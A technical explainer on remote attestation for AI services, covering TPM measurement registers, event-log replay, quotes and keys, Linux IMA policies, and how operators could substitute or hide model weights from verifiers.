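# Recording AI models, servers and prompts in hardware measurement registers and event logs

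## Background: hashes, registers, logs and signed reports

Remote attestation lets one computer give another signed evidence of the software it has loaded. The evidence comes from measurement registers, which are small stores in a processor or security chip that software can update in only one restricted way. An event log, which is an ordinary file, lists what went into the registers. Engineers first used remote attestation to check how a PC or server had started up. They now also use it to identify the parts of an AI service: the model's weights (the numbers that training produces), the program that runs the model, the prompts, and the settings of agents.

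The people who want this information usually have no access to the machine. A customer sends text to a network address and gets text back, and only the operator can see what produced it. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a paper on verifying the output of commercial AI services, lists substitutions the operator could make without the customer seeing them: running a smaller model at busy hours, storing the weights at lower numerical precision, skipping layers, shortening the context window, using a cheaper system prompt (the standing instructions placed before each user's text), or returning a stored answer to a similar earlier request. If the model works as an agent and calls tools, the customer also cannot see which tools and permissions the operator has configured.

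*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a public agency that scores grant proposals with the help of a language model. Applicants and auditors want evidence that the agency used the declared model, scoring rubric and prompt template to process a proposal. The agency wants to keep the model and rubric from applicants, who would otherwise tailor their proposals to the model. A scheme that serves both sides has to identify the files without disclosing them.

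### Hashes and the extend rule

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short, fixed-length string called a digest (32 bytes with the common function SHA-256). The same file always gives the same digest, and changing a single bit gives an unrelated one. Nobody can feasibly recover a file from its digest or find two different files with the same digest (a collision), so an operator can publish 32 bytes that identify several hundred gigabytes of weights without revealing them. Digests hide short files less well, because anyone who can guess a prompt can hash the guess and compare. *Attestable Audit* (Imamura, 2026), a paper on attesting proprietary software, therefore assumes that the hidden files are too unpredictable for brute-force guessing.

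A measurement is a digest that a program takes of code, data or configuration so that the machine can report it later. If the program merely wrote its measurements to a file, malicious software could overwrite them. A measurement register closes that route. Osborn and Challener (2013) explain that software cannot set such a register directly. It can only send an "extend" command with a hash value, and the hardware then computes

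new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

where H is the hash function and ‖ joins two strings end to end. One register of fixed size can take in thousands of measurements this way.

Take a register that starts at R₀, a string of zeros. Let s be the digest of an inference server (the program that loads a model and answers requests), and let w be the digest of a weights manifest, a file that lists the digest of every weights file. Extending the register with s and then with w gives

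R₁ = H(R₀ ‖ s)

R₂ = H(R₁ ‖ w) = H(H(R₀ ‖ s) ‖ w)

With the order swapped, the result is

R₂′ = H(H(R₀ ‖ w) ‖ s)

Barring a hash collision, R₂ and R₂′ differ, because they could be equal only if their inputs were equal. All the digests have the same length, so equal inputs would need matching halves, which requires w = s. The server and the manifest are different files, so w and s differ. By the same reasoning, replacing the approved manifest with another changes R₂ and every value later computed from it.

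Removing an entry fails for a related reason. Suppose an operator has started a modified server, with digest s, and wants the register to look as if the approved server, with digest a, had started instead. The register holds H(R₀ ‖ s) and the operator needs H(R₀ ‖ a). Extending is the only available command, so the operator must find some x for which

H(R₁ ‖ x) = H(R₀ ‖ a)

Because R₁ differs from R₀, such an x would be a collision. Extending the register more times leaves the same problem at the last step. A restart returns the register to R₀, but it also stops the modified server, and measurement begins again from the first code that runs.

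Osborn and Challener argue that a register value is unique by assuming that the hash function is one-to-one. No function from long files to short digests can be one-to-one, but the argument still holds under the weaker assumption that nobody can find a collision.

Google Cloud's *Remote attestation overview* works through the values of the register that records the firmware of its virtual machines. The register starts at zero. On a machine with AMD SEV, an older memory-encryption technology, it changes to 0c3684a7… (the first eight of 64 hexadecimal digits) after the digest of the firmware's version string is recorded, to 509f590b… after a digest that identifies the machine's memory-protection technology, and to a0b5ff33… after a closing marker, the digest of four zero bytes. On a machine with SEV's successor, AMD SEV-SNP, one byte of the data hashed for the second digest is 4 instead of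 1, and the final value is 50597a27….

### Who measures and who checks

*RFC 9334* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), the Internet Engineering Task Force's architecture for remote attestation, points out that a TPM, the security chip found in most PCs, collects nothing by itself and needs some other component to feed it values. An entry for a model's weights is thus only as reliable as the program that made it. A dishonest server could extend a register with the digest of the approved weights and then load different ones.

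Each program measures the next before starting it. The firmware measures the boot loader, the boot loader measures the operating system kernel, and the kernel measures the server. A dishonest server therefore cannot remove its own digest, which is already in a register when the server starts. Imamura applies this to an open-source server that loads secret weights. The verifier first confirms that the server is the published one, whose source anyone can inspect, and so accepts the weights digest that the server computed.

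No earlier program can measure the first component in the chain. Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library* (2019), the TPM specification, calls such a component a root of trust and defines it as one that must behave as expected because nobody could detect its misbehaviour. Anyone relying on it has to trust a certificate from the manufacturer instead of checking it.

Birkholz and colleagues name the roles. The attester is the machine that produces the evidence. The verifier appraises it, and the relying party, here the customer or auditor, acts on the result. An endorser, usually the chip maker, vouches for the hardware and its keys. The verifier also needs reference values, the digests it expects to find, which commonly come from the software's publisher. One person can hold several roles. For example, a customer with the right tools can be both verifier and relying party.

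The evidence is a statement of register values, signed with a key that the hardware protects. It is usually called a quote for TPMs and Intel's TDX, and an attestation report for AMD's SEV-SNP.

### Replaying the log

From R₂ alone nobody can recover s or w. The verifier therefore also asks for the event log, which lists the measurements in the order in which software extended them. The log lies in ordinary storage, and anyone who controls the machine can edit it. Replay is the procedure that makes it usable:

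1. Check the signature on the report and follow its certificates up to the maker's root key, confirming that the maker has not revoked the key or the firmware version. This rules out a report that the operator composed in ordinary software, and any change to the values after signing.
2. Check the nonce, an unpredictable number that the verifier sent with its request and that must appear in the signed report. This rules out an honest report that the operator saved before swapping the software.
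3. Set a simulated register v to the starting value R₀. For each measurement m in the log that belongs to this register, in order, replace v with H(v ‖ m).
4. Compare v with the signed register value. If they match, nobody has altered, dropped, inserted or reordered a digest in the log. If they differ, discard the whole log, because the mismatch gives no clue to which entry is wrong.
5. Only now read the entries, and compare their digests with the reference values. This rules out a server, a set of weights or a prompt that the verifier does not accept.

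*RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), a guide to attesting routers and other network equipment, prescribes the same checks and adds a time limit between request and appraisal. The verifier should not trust a device that fails any of them. If the register holds a known good value, the verifier can skip the log. The verifier cannot confirm one log entry on its own, because the recomputation needs every entry that went into the register. The guide therefore suggests keeping rare and important events, such as configuration changes, in a different register from high-volume routine ones.

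Each step establishes a little less than it seems to. A fresh nonce shows that the signature is recent but not that the measurements are, as Birkholz and colleagues stress, so a report signed today may contain digests that the machine computed months ago. A match in step 4 shows only that the log is a complete record of what software extended into the registers. If a server loads a prompt template that no program measures, the log still matches the registers but doesn't include the template.

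The match also verifies only the digests. In a log line that reads "approved model" next to a digest d, the register covers d, but the label may be free text that anybody could have written. Google Cloud warns of a vulnerability of this kind in the field that gives an event's type, and advises verifiers to use an established log parser instead of writing their own. Replaying the log cannot verify entries that leave the register unchanged, such as those of type "no action" in Google's firmware log.

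Step 5 has a different gap when the weights are secret. The verifier can compute the reference value itself for a public file, but for a closed model it has to trust the value the provider gives. Imamura says the customer then knows only that "something with this digest is running". The customer can still check whether the digest changed from one month to the next, or whether it matches the digest of the model that an outside laboratory tested. Imamura proposes to strengthen the second comparison by running the tests inside an attested machine, whose signed report would tie the weights digest to a benchmark score. The prototype only ties the digest of a Python script to the findings of a code scanner.

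### Launch values, runtime values and per-report values

The fields of a quote or report get their values at different times, and this timing determines which AI artifacts each field can cover. Much of the evidence discussed here comes from confidential virtual machines, whose memory the host computer cannot read.

| Kind of value | When it takes effect | Who supplies it | Possible content for an AI service |
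|---|---|---|---|
| Launch value | At the machine's start, then fixed until shutdown | The hardware, which hashes the initial memory, or the host, which can fill in a field of its own | Firmware and kernel; the digest of a policy that names the permitted software |
| Runtime value | At any time after the start, by extension | Software inside the machine | Server program, weights manifest, prompt template, agent settings |
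| Per-report value | At each request for a report | The software that makes the request | Nonce; digest of one prompt and its answer |

Launch values are the easiest to check, since each is a single digest with no log to replay, but they cannot be updated while the machine is running. In Bicakci's design for grant evaluation, the launch measurement covers the server program, the weights, the rubric and the prompt template together, and the verifier compares it with a manifest that the agency signed and published in advance. This suits an agency whose rules stay fixed for a funding round, but a company that edits its system prompt every day would have to restart the machine for each edit.

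A launch value can be safe to use even when an untrusted host supplies it. Imamura describes how the open-source project Confidential Containers does this. The host writes the digest of a software policy into the launch field and passes the policy to a program inside the virtual machine. That program hashes the policy and starts nothing unless the result matches the field. The verifier reads the same field in the report, so it can detect whether the host supplied a different policy.

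Software can extend runtime values as a service loads weights and changes settings, and these values keep a history because no extension erases an earlier one. A per-report value shows only what the software supplied for that report. This makes it convenient for tying evidence to one conversation, but it cannot by itself show that nothing else happened between reports.

Practical systems combine these kinds of record, partly because hardware reports are slow to produce. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026), a design for running a model on several parties' private data, hashes the weights once at start-up and reuses the digest for all later requests. The protected environment creates a signing key in its own memory and has the hardware attest to it once. The key then signs the digests of each request's input and output, which takes far less time than producing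 a hardware report for each answer.

### The threat model

Remote attestation is designed on the assumption that the operator may be hostile. The operator, or an intruder with the same powers, can change files on disk, edit the log, replace the server, intercept network traffic, and refuse to answer. Imamura treats the hardware's root of trust and the chip vendor's certificates as trusted, and the host's operating system, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and everything else outside the protected environment as untrusted. A verifier trusts the log only if replaying it reproduces the register values, and trusts software inside the protected machine only if its measurement matches a reference value.

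These assumptions leave the chip maker in a strong position, and physical attacks are putting them in doubt. Imamura cites TEE.fail, an attack that extracted attestation signing keys from current machines by tapping the memory bus with equipment costing less than a thousand dollars. With such a key, an attacker can sign any register values and write a log to match, so step 1 and every later step pass. The attack needs physical access, which a remote hacker lacks but the server's owner has. This is a problem for AI services because the party with a motive to run a cheaper model than advertised may also own the building. Imamura recommends placing the machines that run audits with a neutral host, such as a cloud provider. Doing the same with AI servers would help customers of a company that rents them, but does little for customers of a company that runs its own data centres.

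Where a register is held also affects whom a customer must trust. In many cloud machines, the TPM is a program that the provider's hypervisor manages. Google Cloud classes evidence from such a virtual TPM as software attested, unlike values that an AMD security processor or Intel's TDX module holds outside the provider's control. The extend rule and replay procedure are the same in both cases, but a customer who relies on a hypervisor-managed register must also trust the cloud provider.

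## The TPM's registers and the first measurement logs (from 1999)

The oldest registers now used for AI measurements are the platform configuration registers (PCRs) of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip. Compaq, Hewlett-Packard, IBM, Intel and Microsoft formed an alliance in 1999 to design the chip, and Trusted Computing Group took over the work in 2003. The group's *TPM Main Part 2 TPM Structures* (2003), part of the TPM 1.2 specification, defines a single hash over several PCRs. The chip signs this hash when it produces a quote.

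### Measured boot

Computer makers built PCRs for measured boot. In measured boot, each start-up stage measures the next and logs the measurement before handing over control. It does not block any code, whereas verified boot (Secure Boot on a PC) checks signatures and normally halts when one is wrong. *TPMSpy* (Lacko and Švenda, 2026) explains that a malicious boot loader can still run on a machine with measured boot, but its digest stays on record.

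A small piece of trusted firmware starts the chain by measuring itself. The firmware also measures its settings, any plug-in cards and the boot loader, and the boot loader measures the kernel and its command line. On many Linux systems, the kernel and its first programs continue the measurements. The TPM has no room for the firmware's log, so the firmware keeps it in ordinary memory and passes it to the operating system.

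Lacko and Švenda tested how complete these logs are by recording every command sent from a virtual machine to a software TPM, whether or not the machine logged it. They booted a Linux system 1,000 times for each version of systemd (the program that starts services on most Linux systems) from 245 to 258. The recordings matched the logs, but the firmware's log did not include entries from Linux IMA, the kernel's file log, or from systemd's own tools, which were kept in two separate files. A verifier who asks only for the firmware log therefore cannot reproduce the values of several registers.

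From 2016, systemd's boot loader measured the kernel command line into PCR 8, but no manual mentioned this until 2021. A verifier in those years would have found an entry that no published description explained. Like every log check, the recorder also misses any component that nobody measured.

### Twenty-four registers and their banks

The Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025), a draft update of the rules for PC chips, requires at least 24 PCRs, numbered 0 to 23, in each bank, the set of registers for one hash algorithm. The draft requires banks for SHA-256 and SHA-384 and allows others. PCR 8 in the SHA-256 bank and PCR 8 in the SHA-384 bank are therefore separate registers with different contents, and an extend command changes only the banks for which it supplies a digest. Software that measures weights should extend every active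 bank. If it skips one, anyone with access to the chip can later extend that bank with measurements of their choosing and present a quote of it.

Who uses which register is a matter of convention. The table combines the reset rules in the Trusted Computing Group's draft with the uses listed in the UAPI Group's *UAPI.7 Linux TPM PCR Registry*, which Linux developers maintain.

| PCR | Usual writer on Linux | Main contents | Reset without a reboot? |
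|---|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | Firmware | Firmware code and settings; boot loader (4); partition table (5); Secure Boot settings (7) | No |
| 8–9 | GRUB boot loader, kernel | Boot commands (8); files the boot loader reads (9) | No |
| 10 | Kernel | Linux IMA's file measurements | No |
| 11–13 | systemd's boot tools | Kernel image and boot phases (11); command line (12); system extensions (13) | No |
| 14 | shim, a small first-stage loader | Certificates that the machine's owner has added | No |
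| 15 | systemd | Disk key, machine ID, file systems | No |
| 16 | Debugging | Anything | Yes, by ordinary software |
| 17–22 | Dynamic launch | Software started by a special processor instruction | Yes, by a new dynamic launch; 20–22 also by privileged software |
| 23 | Applications | Anything | Yes, by ordinary software |

A dynamic launch begins a fresh chain of measurements on a machine that is already running. PCRs 17 to 22 start with every bit set to one. Only a dynamic launch can reset PCRs 17 to 19, so a verifier can use their values to tell whether one took place. PCR 0 can also start from a nonzero value, since its first value records the privilege level from which the firmware started the chip. A verifier replaying the event log therefore has to begin from the right value for each register.

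PCR 23 looks like the natural home for an AI model, because the convention gives it to applications and nothing else on the machine uses it. Suppose a service extends it with w, the digest of the approved weights manifest. The register then holds H(0 ‖ w). An operator who wants to run a cheaper model with digest c can let the service record c, giving H(0 ‖ c), and then send the chip a reset command, which returns the register to 0. One more extend, with w, gives

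H(0 ‖ w)

An honest machine would show this same value. No command resets PCR 8, so the same attempt there would give H(H(0 ‖ c) ‖ w), which still depends on the digest c. The Trusted Computing Group's draft requires an empty password for every PCR, so a reset requires no secret. The draft also exempts PCRs 16 and 23 from the counter that rises when other registers change. A verifier can rely on PCR 23 only if the other registers identify an operating system that stops programs from sending the reset command.

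Some products use resettable registers. Anjuna, which sells software for running containers in confidential virtual machines, puts the application image and its configuration in PCR 15 and the digest of the image-signing key in PCR 16. Customers can release secrets based on the signing key alone. If the machine's virtual TPM follows the PC rules, a program inside the machine with access to the TPM could reset PCR 16 and enter the digest of a key it doesn't hold, so a careful customer would also check PCR 15.

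Even PCRs 0 to 15 are protected only against software attacks. Lacko and Švenda cite attacks that reset a separate TPM chip through its wiring while the computer kept running. The attacker could then send the chip the measurements of a clean boot.

### The quote and the key behind it

To obtain a quote, the verifier picks a set of PCRs and sends a nonce. The chip computes one composite digest over the chosen registers,

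composite = H(P₀ ‖ P₁ ‖ … ‖ Pₖ)

where the P's are the register values. It signs this digest together with the nonce and the list of selected registers. The register values travel beside the signed message, unsigned. The verifier hashes them to check that they give the composite, and can then replay the logs against each value.

The nonce helps only if the verifier compares it with the value it sent. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (2026) describes a quote over PCRs 1 to 4 of a software TPM, with the digest of an AI agent's recorded outcome in PCR 4. The quote correctly included the verifier's nonce, but the TPM scheme in Veraison, an open-source verifier, did not check it, so an old quote could pass as a new one.

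Two keys connect the signature on a quote to a real chip. The manufacturer gives each TPM an endorsement key whose private half stays in the chip, and issues a certificate for the public half. As *Peacock* (2026), a paper on monitoring firmware, notes, the chip cannot sign quotes with this key and must create a separate attestation key. The verifier then proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the endorsement key's certificate against the manufacturer's root certificate.
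2. It encrypts a random secret to the endorsement key, and binds the ciphertext to a digest of the attestation key's public part and attributes.
3. The chip decrypts the secret only if it holds an attestation key that matches this digest.
4. The operator returns the secret, which shows that both keys are in the same chip. The verifier can now accept quotes that the attestation key signs.

*ESAU* (2026), a paper on attesting groups of small devices, describes how the verifier can instead leave this work to a privacy certification authority, a third party that checks the endorsement key and vouches for the attestation key. The machine's owner then doesn't have to show every verifier the same permanent chip identity.

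Neither route proves that the chip sits in the machine that answers the customer's prompts. An operator could keep one correctly configured server, forward every request for a quote to it, and answer prompts with a cheaper model elsewhere. One remedy is to measure the public key that the server uses to secure its network connections. A customer whose connection uses that key then knows that the connection ends at the measured machine, provided that the measured software never releases the private key.

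### Recording a model from an application

The UAPI Group lists a user for every register from 0 to 15, so a program that wants a register no command can reset must share one. The group warns against sharing, mainly because two programs may keep separate logs. If each program has extended the same register ten times, the two logs can be interleaved in 184,756 ways, and a verifier without a record of the order may have to try them all. A register causes less trouble if its usual writer is absent. For example, PCR 8 is free on a machine that starts without GRUB.

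With the common command-line tools for TPM 2.0, a service that loads weights on such a machine would do this:

1. Run `sha256sum weights.manifest` to compute the digest w of the file that lists every weights file.
2. Run `tpm2_pcrextend 8:sha256=w`, with the 64 hexadecimal digits in place of w. This sends the chip the command TPM2_PCR_Extend. If the SHA-384 bank is active, the same call should also supply a SHA-384 digest.
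3. Append the register number, the digest and a description to the service's own log, and only then load the weights.
4. Run `tpm2_createek` and `tpm2_createak` once to create the endorsement and attestation keys. The verifier runs `tpm2_makecredential` and the machine answers with `tpm2_activatecredential`, which carries out the exchange of the secret.
5. When a nonce arrives, run `tpm2_quote` with the attestation key, the list of registers and the nonce, and send the result with all the logs.
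6. The verifier runs `tpm2_checkquote` with the same nonce and replays the logs.

The quote must also cover the registers filled at boot, which help to identify the software that extended PCR 8.

systemd offers a working model of such a log. Its tool systemd-pcrextend measures facts about the running system and writes each one to /run/log/systemd/tpm2-measure.log. It hashes a labelled string, such as "machine-id:" followed by the identifier, so the register covers the label as well as the value. A service could measure "weights:", a model name and w in the same way, and nobody could then relabel the entry in the log. By default systemd makes these measurements only when its own boot stub started the kernel. Lacko and Švenda found none of them on standard installations of Ubuntu 24 and Fedora 41 to 43, which start through GRUB.

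systemd's developers have also worked around the shortage of registers. Poettering (2024), in *Measured Boot, Secure Attestation & co, with systemd*, proposed building extra ones in the chip's general-purpose storage, which has a mode that allows only extension. systemd calls these NvPCRs and gives them names instead of numbers. Anyone with access to the chip can delete and recreate such a slot, which would amount to a reset. systemd therefore measures the slot's attributes into PCR 9 at boot and lets only the early boot environment make the first write, so a slot recreated later under the same rules stays unusable. An ordinary quote leaves out these slots, and the verifier has to request a separate signed statement, through the command TPM2_NV_Certify. systemd already keeps a record of user logins this way, and an AI service could define a slot for its weights.

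Extending a register is slow by the standards of a server. Bottomley (2024) quotes a benchmark by the kernel developer Roberto Sassu in which 12,313 extends took 102.8 seconds, or about 8.3 milliseconds each. With the kernel's protection against tampering on the wires to the chip, the same run took 1,941.71 seconds, which a set of improvements cut to 404.4 seconds. *simTPM* (2019) measured 21 milliseconds per extend on the embedded TPM of a laptop or small computer, and Microsoft's *TPM Extend Operation Performance*, a hardware certification test, sets the limit at 20 milliseconds.

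The delay from extends hardly matters for model weights, since one extend covers the whole manifest and hashing hundreds of gigabytes takes minutes. It would matter for recording every prompt, because one chip handles about 120 extends a second at Sassu's fastest rate and about 30 at the improved protected rate, shared by all the machine's users. Sending extends in the background would hide the delay. A kernel developer who had tried it wrote, in a discussion of the patch *ima*, that the speed was excellent but that it broke the rule of extending the register before using the file.

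### AICert: registers for a training run

AICert, a tool from the French company Mithril Security, was an early application of these registers to AI. Its certificates tie a model's weights to the code and data used in training. Millet announced it in *AICert v1.0*, with support from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology. The proof of concept covers fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model.

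According to Mithril Security's *AICert tech overview*, AICert first starts a virtual machine at a cloud provider such as Azure, and the boot fills PCRs 0 to 13. The AICert server then hashes its own network certificate into PCR 15 and the training inputs, including the base model, into PCR 14. After training, it hashes the outputs into PCR 8 and requests a quote over all the registers. Mithril Security's *Attestation with Trusted Platform Modules* says in its overview that inputs and weights go into "the last two PCRs", but the details further down the same page contradict this and agree with the *AICert tech overview*.

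Under the Trusted Computing Group's rules, no command can reset PCR 8, 14 or 15, so AICert avoids the weakness of PCR 23. But it shares registers with other software. PCR 8 may already hold boot entries when the output digests are added, and the verifier then needs those entries too. AICert's software checks the boot registers against known values, but users have to compare the hashes for PCRs 8, 14 and 15 by hand. The documented procedure uses SHA-1 for some of these comparisons, although researchers demonstrated a SHA-1 collision in 2017.

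An AICert certificate shows that particular code ran on particular inputs. To learn what the inputs contained, someone has to obtain and read them. When a model is fine-tuned, the base model is one of the inputs, and the certificate does not cover the data used to train it. The certificate therefore supports much less than Millet's claim that AICert lets providers prove they did not train a model on copyrighted or biased data. The user must also trust the cloud provider, which runs the virtual TPM.

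The project appears dormant. In mid-2025, Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, listed the last code change as 25 June 2024. The repository was not archived and had 15 stars.

### Devices already in the field

The TPM's remaining advantage is that factories, hospitals and offices already own many machines that have one but lack hardware for confidential virtual machines. Trzupek, in *From Trust Assumptions to Trust Evidence*, a 2026 presentation for the certificate company DigiCert, gives the example of an MRI scanner that runs a diagnostic model. The regulator cleared the scanner in a fixed configuration, and the hospital cannot take it offline for a redesign. Trzupek would record the PCR values once in a known good state, sign and encrypt the weights, and release the decryption key only when a fresh quote matches the recorded values. The scanner would enforce this at start-up and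 at key release but never during a scan, since shutting down the model with a patient inside the machine would itself be a hazard.

The presentation contains a log from what it calls a real deployment. That log shows a confidential virtual machine and an Intel TDX register, so it is not evidence that the method works on an old scanner. Trzupek also notes that publishers of model weights, unlike firmware makers, have no agreed formats for publishing reference values.

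Experiments with models in PCRs are still small. In *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, Sokolov (2026) extended PCR 3 of a software TPM with a digest that stood in for a model. He put the hash of an agent's recorded outcome, together with a nonce, in the quote's nonce field. The verifier accepted the good state, reported a mismatch when Sokolov changed the model digest, and rejected both an old quote and a forged outcome. The experiment used no real model file or physical chip, and on a real PC the firmware already writes to PCR 3. Sokolov adds that many deployments today do not measure the model.

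*Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) proposes that edge devices, which run models outside data centres, request a quote for every answer. The quote's nonce field would carry a record containing the hashes of the query, the response and the weights manifest. Because software supplies this record, the verifier would also check the software by comparing the PCRs with a published system image. The comparison covers the software only as it was when measured. An ordinary TPM does not encrypt memory, and an operator who can alter memory after the measurement can change the server or the weights without changing any register.

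## Linux IMA: the kernel logs model files and programs as they are opened (from 2004)

AICert and Sokolov's test both relied on a program that explicitly extended a register. With the Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), the Linux kernel does this instead, so an inference server needs no changes. The kernel hashes every file that matches an administrator's rules when a program opens or runs it.

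IMA began as a research system at IBM. Measured boot at that time ended with the boot loader. Sailer, Zhang and colleagues continued it up to the applications by changing about 4,000 lines of Linux, as described in *Design and Implementation of a TCG-based Integrity Measurement Architecture* (2004). Their kernel hashed programs, libraries and kernel modules before they ran and kept the hashes in an ordered list in its own memory. It also extended a TPM register with each hash, so that nobody could alter the list unnoticed.

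The list stayed short, with no more than 500 entries on a workstation used to write the paper, compile programs and browse the web, and about 250 on a typical web server. Terra, a rival system, hashed virtual machine disks block by block and produced about 20 megabytes of hashes for a 4-gigabyte partition. A verifier could learn little from a changed block hash because a block has no obvious meaning, whereas it could look up a file's hash in a list of known programs.

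IBM's first patches for the official kernel met objections in 2005. According to LWN's *The Integrity Measurement Architecture*, James Morris questioned building IMA as a security module, a design that also kept users from running SELinux (a system of security labels) beside it. Pavel Machek objected that an attacker could put malicious code in a script, since the kernel would record only the interpreter. Reiner Sailer answered that a few extra lines in the shell would make it measure its scripts too. IMA entered the kernel in version 2.6.30, about a year before Edge's *The return of EVM* (2010) described it. Machek's objection still matters for AI services because many inference servers are Python programs.

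### One weights file, from open to register

Publishers usually split the weights of a large model into several files, called shards. Suppose a server opens the first of four. The kernel code by Sailer, Hallyn and colleagues, in *ima_main.c*, then does the following:

1. The open call reaches a hook, a point in the kernel where IMA's code runs. The hook for ordinary opens is FILE_CHECK. If the target is not a regular file, IMA stops here, so pipes, network sockets and raw disk devices produce no entry.
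2. IMA compares the file and the process with its policy, the list of rules that an administrator has loaded. If no rule matches, the server gets the file and IMA records nothing.
3. If a rule matches and IMA has not yet measured the file, the kernel reads and hashes the whole of it.
4. The kernel appends a record to its list and then extends PCR 10 with a hash of that record.
5. The open call returns, and the server starts to read the weights.

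The server has to wait during the third step. A kernel that hashes 1.5 gigabytes a second would take over four minutes to hash 400 gigabytes of weights one shard at a time.

A measurement never blocks access to a file, even when it fails. For example, if the kernel runs out of memory while hashing, it skips the record and the server still gets the file. The failure appears only in the system's audit log, which no register protects. An administrator can address this with an "appraise" rule, which makes the kernel refuse files that lack a valid signature or stored hash. If the measurement log contains the digest of a policy with such a rule, a verifier knows that the kernel was refusing unsigned shards as well as listing the ones it opened.

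### What a record contains

Each record consists of a register number (normally 10), a template hash, a template name and the template data. A template is a list of fields. The common template ima-ng has two: the file's digest, with the name of the hash algorithm, and the path by which the program opened the file. Others add a signature (ima-sig) or store the contents of a memory buffer in place of a file (ima-buf). Leaving out the length fields, the kernel computes

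f = H(file contents)

t = H(algorithm ‖ f ‖ path)

and then extends PCR 10 with t.

A line for the shard would look like this in the readable version of the log, with the hashes shortened:

```
10 7c41…09e2 ima-ng sha256:5be0…d813 /srv/weights/model-00001-of-00004.safetensors
```

The path goes into t, so nobody can relabel this entry in the log later. The path is still weak evidence, because an operator can give any file any name or reach it through a link, so the IMA documentation's *Policy Syntax* treats it as a hint. The verifier should compare the digest with the one the publisher lists for that shard and reject entries whose digest is SHA-1.

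The template hash in the log's second column is also normally a SHA-1 value, even on a machine whose TPM uses SHA-256. Some kernels pad this value with twelve zero bytes and extend the SHA-256 register with the result, while others hash the template data again with SHA-256. The verifier has to know which scheme the kernel uses. With padding, the SHA-256 register is no stronger than SHA-1, because two records with the same SHA-1 hash would have the same effect on it.

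The first record, boot_aggregate, describes the boot instead of a file. It contains one digest over the registers that the firmware and boot loader filled:

boot_aggregate = H(PCR 0 ‖ PCR 1 ‖ … ‖ PCR 9)

The IMA documentation's *IMA and EVM Concepts* gives this range without qualification, but the kernel patch *ima* shows that the range depends on the hash algorithm. The kernel hashes PCRs 0 to 7 with SHA-1, and PCRs 0 to 9 with SHA-256 and other newer functions. Zohar, who submitted the change for Linux 5.8, explained that distributions had begun to ship a version of GRUB that extends PCRs 8 and 9, and that she left the SHA-1 value unchanged for backward compatibility.

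The boot_aggregate value ties the file log to a particular boot. The kernel computes this value, so a verifier should also request the boot registers in the quote and check the calculation. The quote should include PCR 12 as well, because boot_aggregate does not cover it and systemd's boot tools record the kernel command line there. An administrator selects IMA's built-in policy on that command line.

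### Why a file appears only once

When IMA logs a file, it marks the file as measured. If a program later opens the file for writing, changes it and closes it, IMA clears the mark and hashes the file again the next time it is opened. The kernel checks each new record against a table of earlier ones and adds it to the log only if it is not already there.

This greatly reduces the TPM's work, but it hides part of a model's history. Suppose a server loads approved weights with digest w in the morning. At noon the operator overwrites the file with a cheaper model, digest c, and reloads the server. The operator then restores w at one o'clock and returns to c at two. The log contains w and c once each, so the verifier learns that something read both since the last boot, but not which one the server is using now. The kernel build option CONFIG_IMA_DISABLE_HTABLE makes IMA log repeats. A verifier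 with no evidence of that option has to reject the machine as soon as c appears.

### A policy for an inference server

A policy is a text file with one rule on each line. A rule applies only if all its conditions hold, and for measurements the kernel uses the first rule that matches. No condition selects files by path, so an administrator cannot simply name the weights directory. One workaround is to give the shards a filesystem of their own and select it by its identifier. The following policy does so for a server that runs under its own account, user number 990:

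```
dont_measure fsmagic=0x9fa0
dont_measure fsmagic=0x62656572
dont_measure fsmagic=0x73636673
measure func=BPRM_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
measure func=MMAP_CHECK mask=MAY_EXEC
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ fsuuid=3f2a9c1e-7b54-4d0e-9a61-c2d8e05f7b19
measure func=FILE_CHECK mask=^MAY_READ uid=990
measure func=MODULE_CHECK
measure func=CRITICAL_DATA
measure func=POLICY_CHECK
```

The first three lines exclude virtual filesystems such as /proc, whose contents the kernel generates. BPRM_CHECK logs every program as it starts, including the inference binary, and MMAP_CHECK logs shared libraries when a program maps them into memory as executable code. The next line logs files on the weights partition when a program opens them for reading, and the caret in its mask includes files opened for both reading and writing. The rule for user 990 logs everything else the server account reads, including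 Python source files, the tokenizer and configuration files. The last three lines log kernel modules, changes to security-critical data in the kernel, and new policies.

The POLICY_CHECK line applies only to policies loaded after the one that contains it. To log this policy file, the administrator can start Linux with the option ima_policy=tcb, which selects a built-in policy that already has such a rule. Writing the file's full path to /sys/kernel/security/ima/policy then makes the kernel read and log the whole file before the policy takes effect. If the administrator copies in the rules line by line instead, the kernel has no file to hash. The IMA documentation's *IMA Policy* recommends trying out a policy on a running system before installing it as the boot-time policy, since a malformed boot-time policy keeps Linux from booting.

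The policy's digest in the log matters because a verifier often wants to check that a file, such as a cheaper model, was not opened. The file's absence from the log means little if the policy would never have recorded it.

### What each condition misses

| Condition | Files it selects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| func=BPRM_CHECK | Programs, when they start | Python modules that an interpreter reads as ordinary files |
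| func=MMAP_CHECK | Files that a program maps as executable | Weights mapped for reading only |
| func=FILE_CHECK | Files that a program opens | Data that arrives by any route except opening a file |
| uid, euid | Files that processes of one account open | The same files when another account opens them |
| fowner | Files that belong to one account | A copy with a different owner |
| fsmagic, fsname | Files on one type of filesystem | Copies on any other type |
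| fsuuid | Files on one partition | Copies on another partition |
| obj_type | Files with one SELinux label | Copies with a different label |

Many servers load weights by mapping the files into memory instead of copying them. The MMAP_CHECK rule doesn't cover these mappings because they aren't executable. The FILE_CHECK rules still apply, since a program must open a file before it can map it.

An adversarial operator can evade the selection methods in the last four rows of the table. To hide a cheaper model, the operator can copy it to another partition or give it another owner, and a rule that selects weights by partition or owner then misses it. Selecting by the account that reads the files is harder to evade, because the server's account has to read the weights wherever they are. The operator can still have a second account read the file and pass the data to the server through shared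 memory, although the program that does this would appear in the log under BPRM_CHECK.

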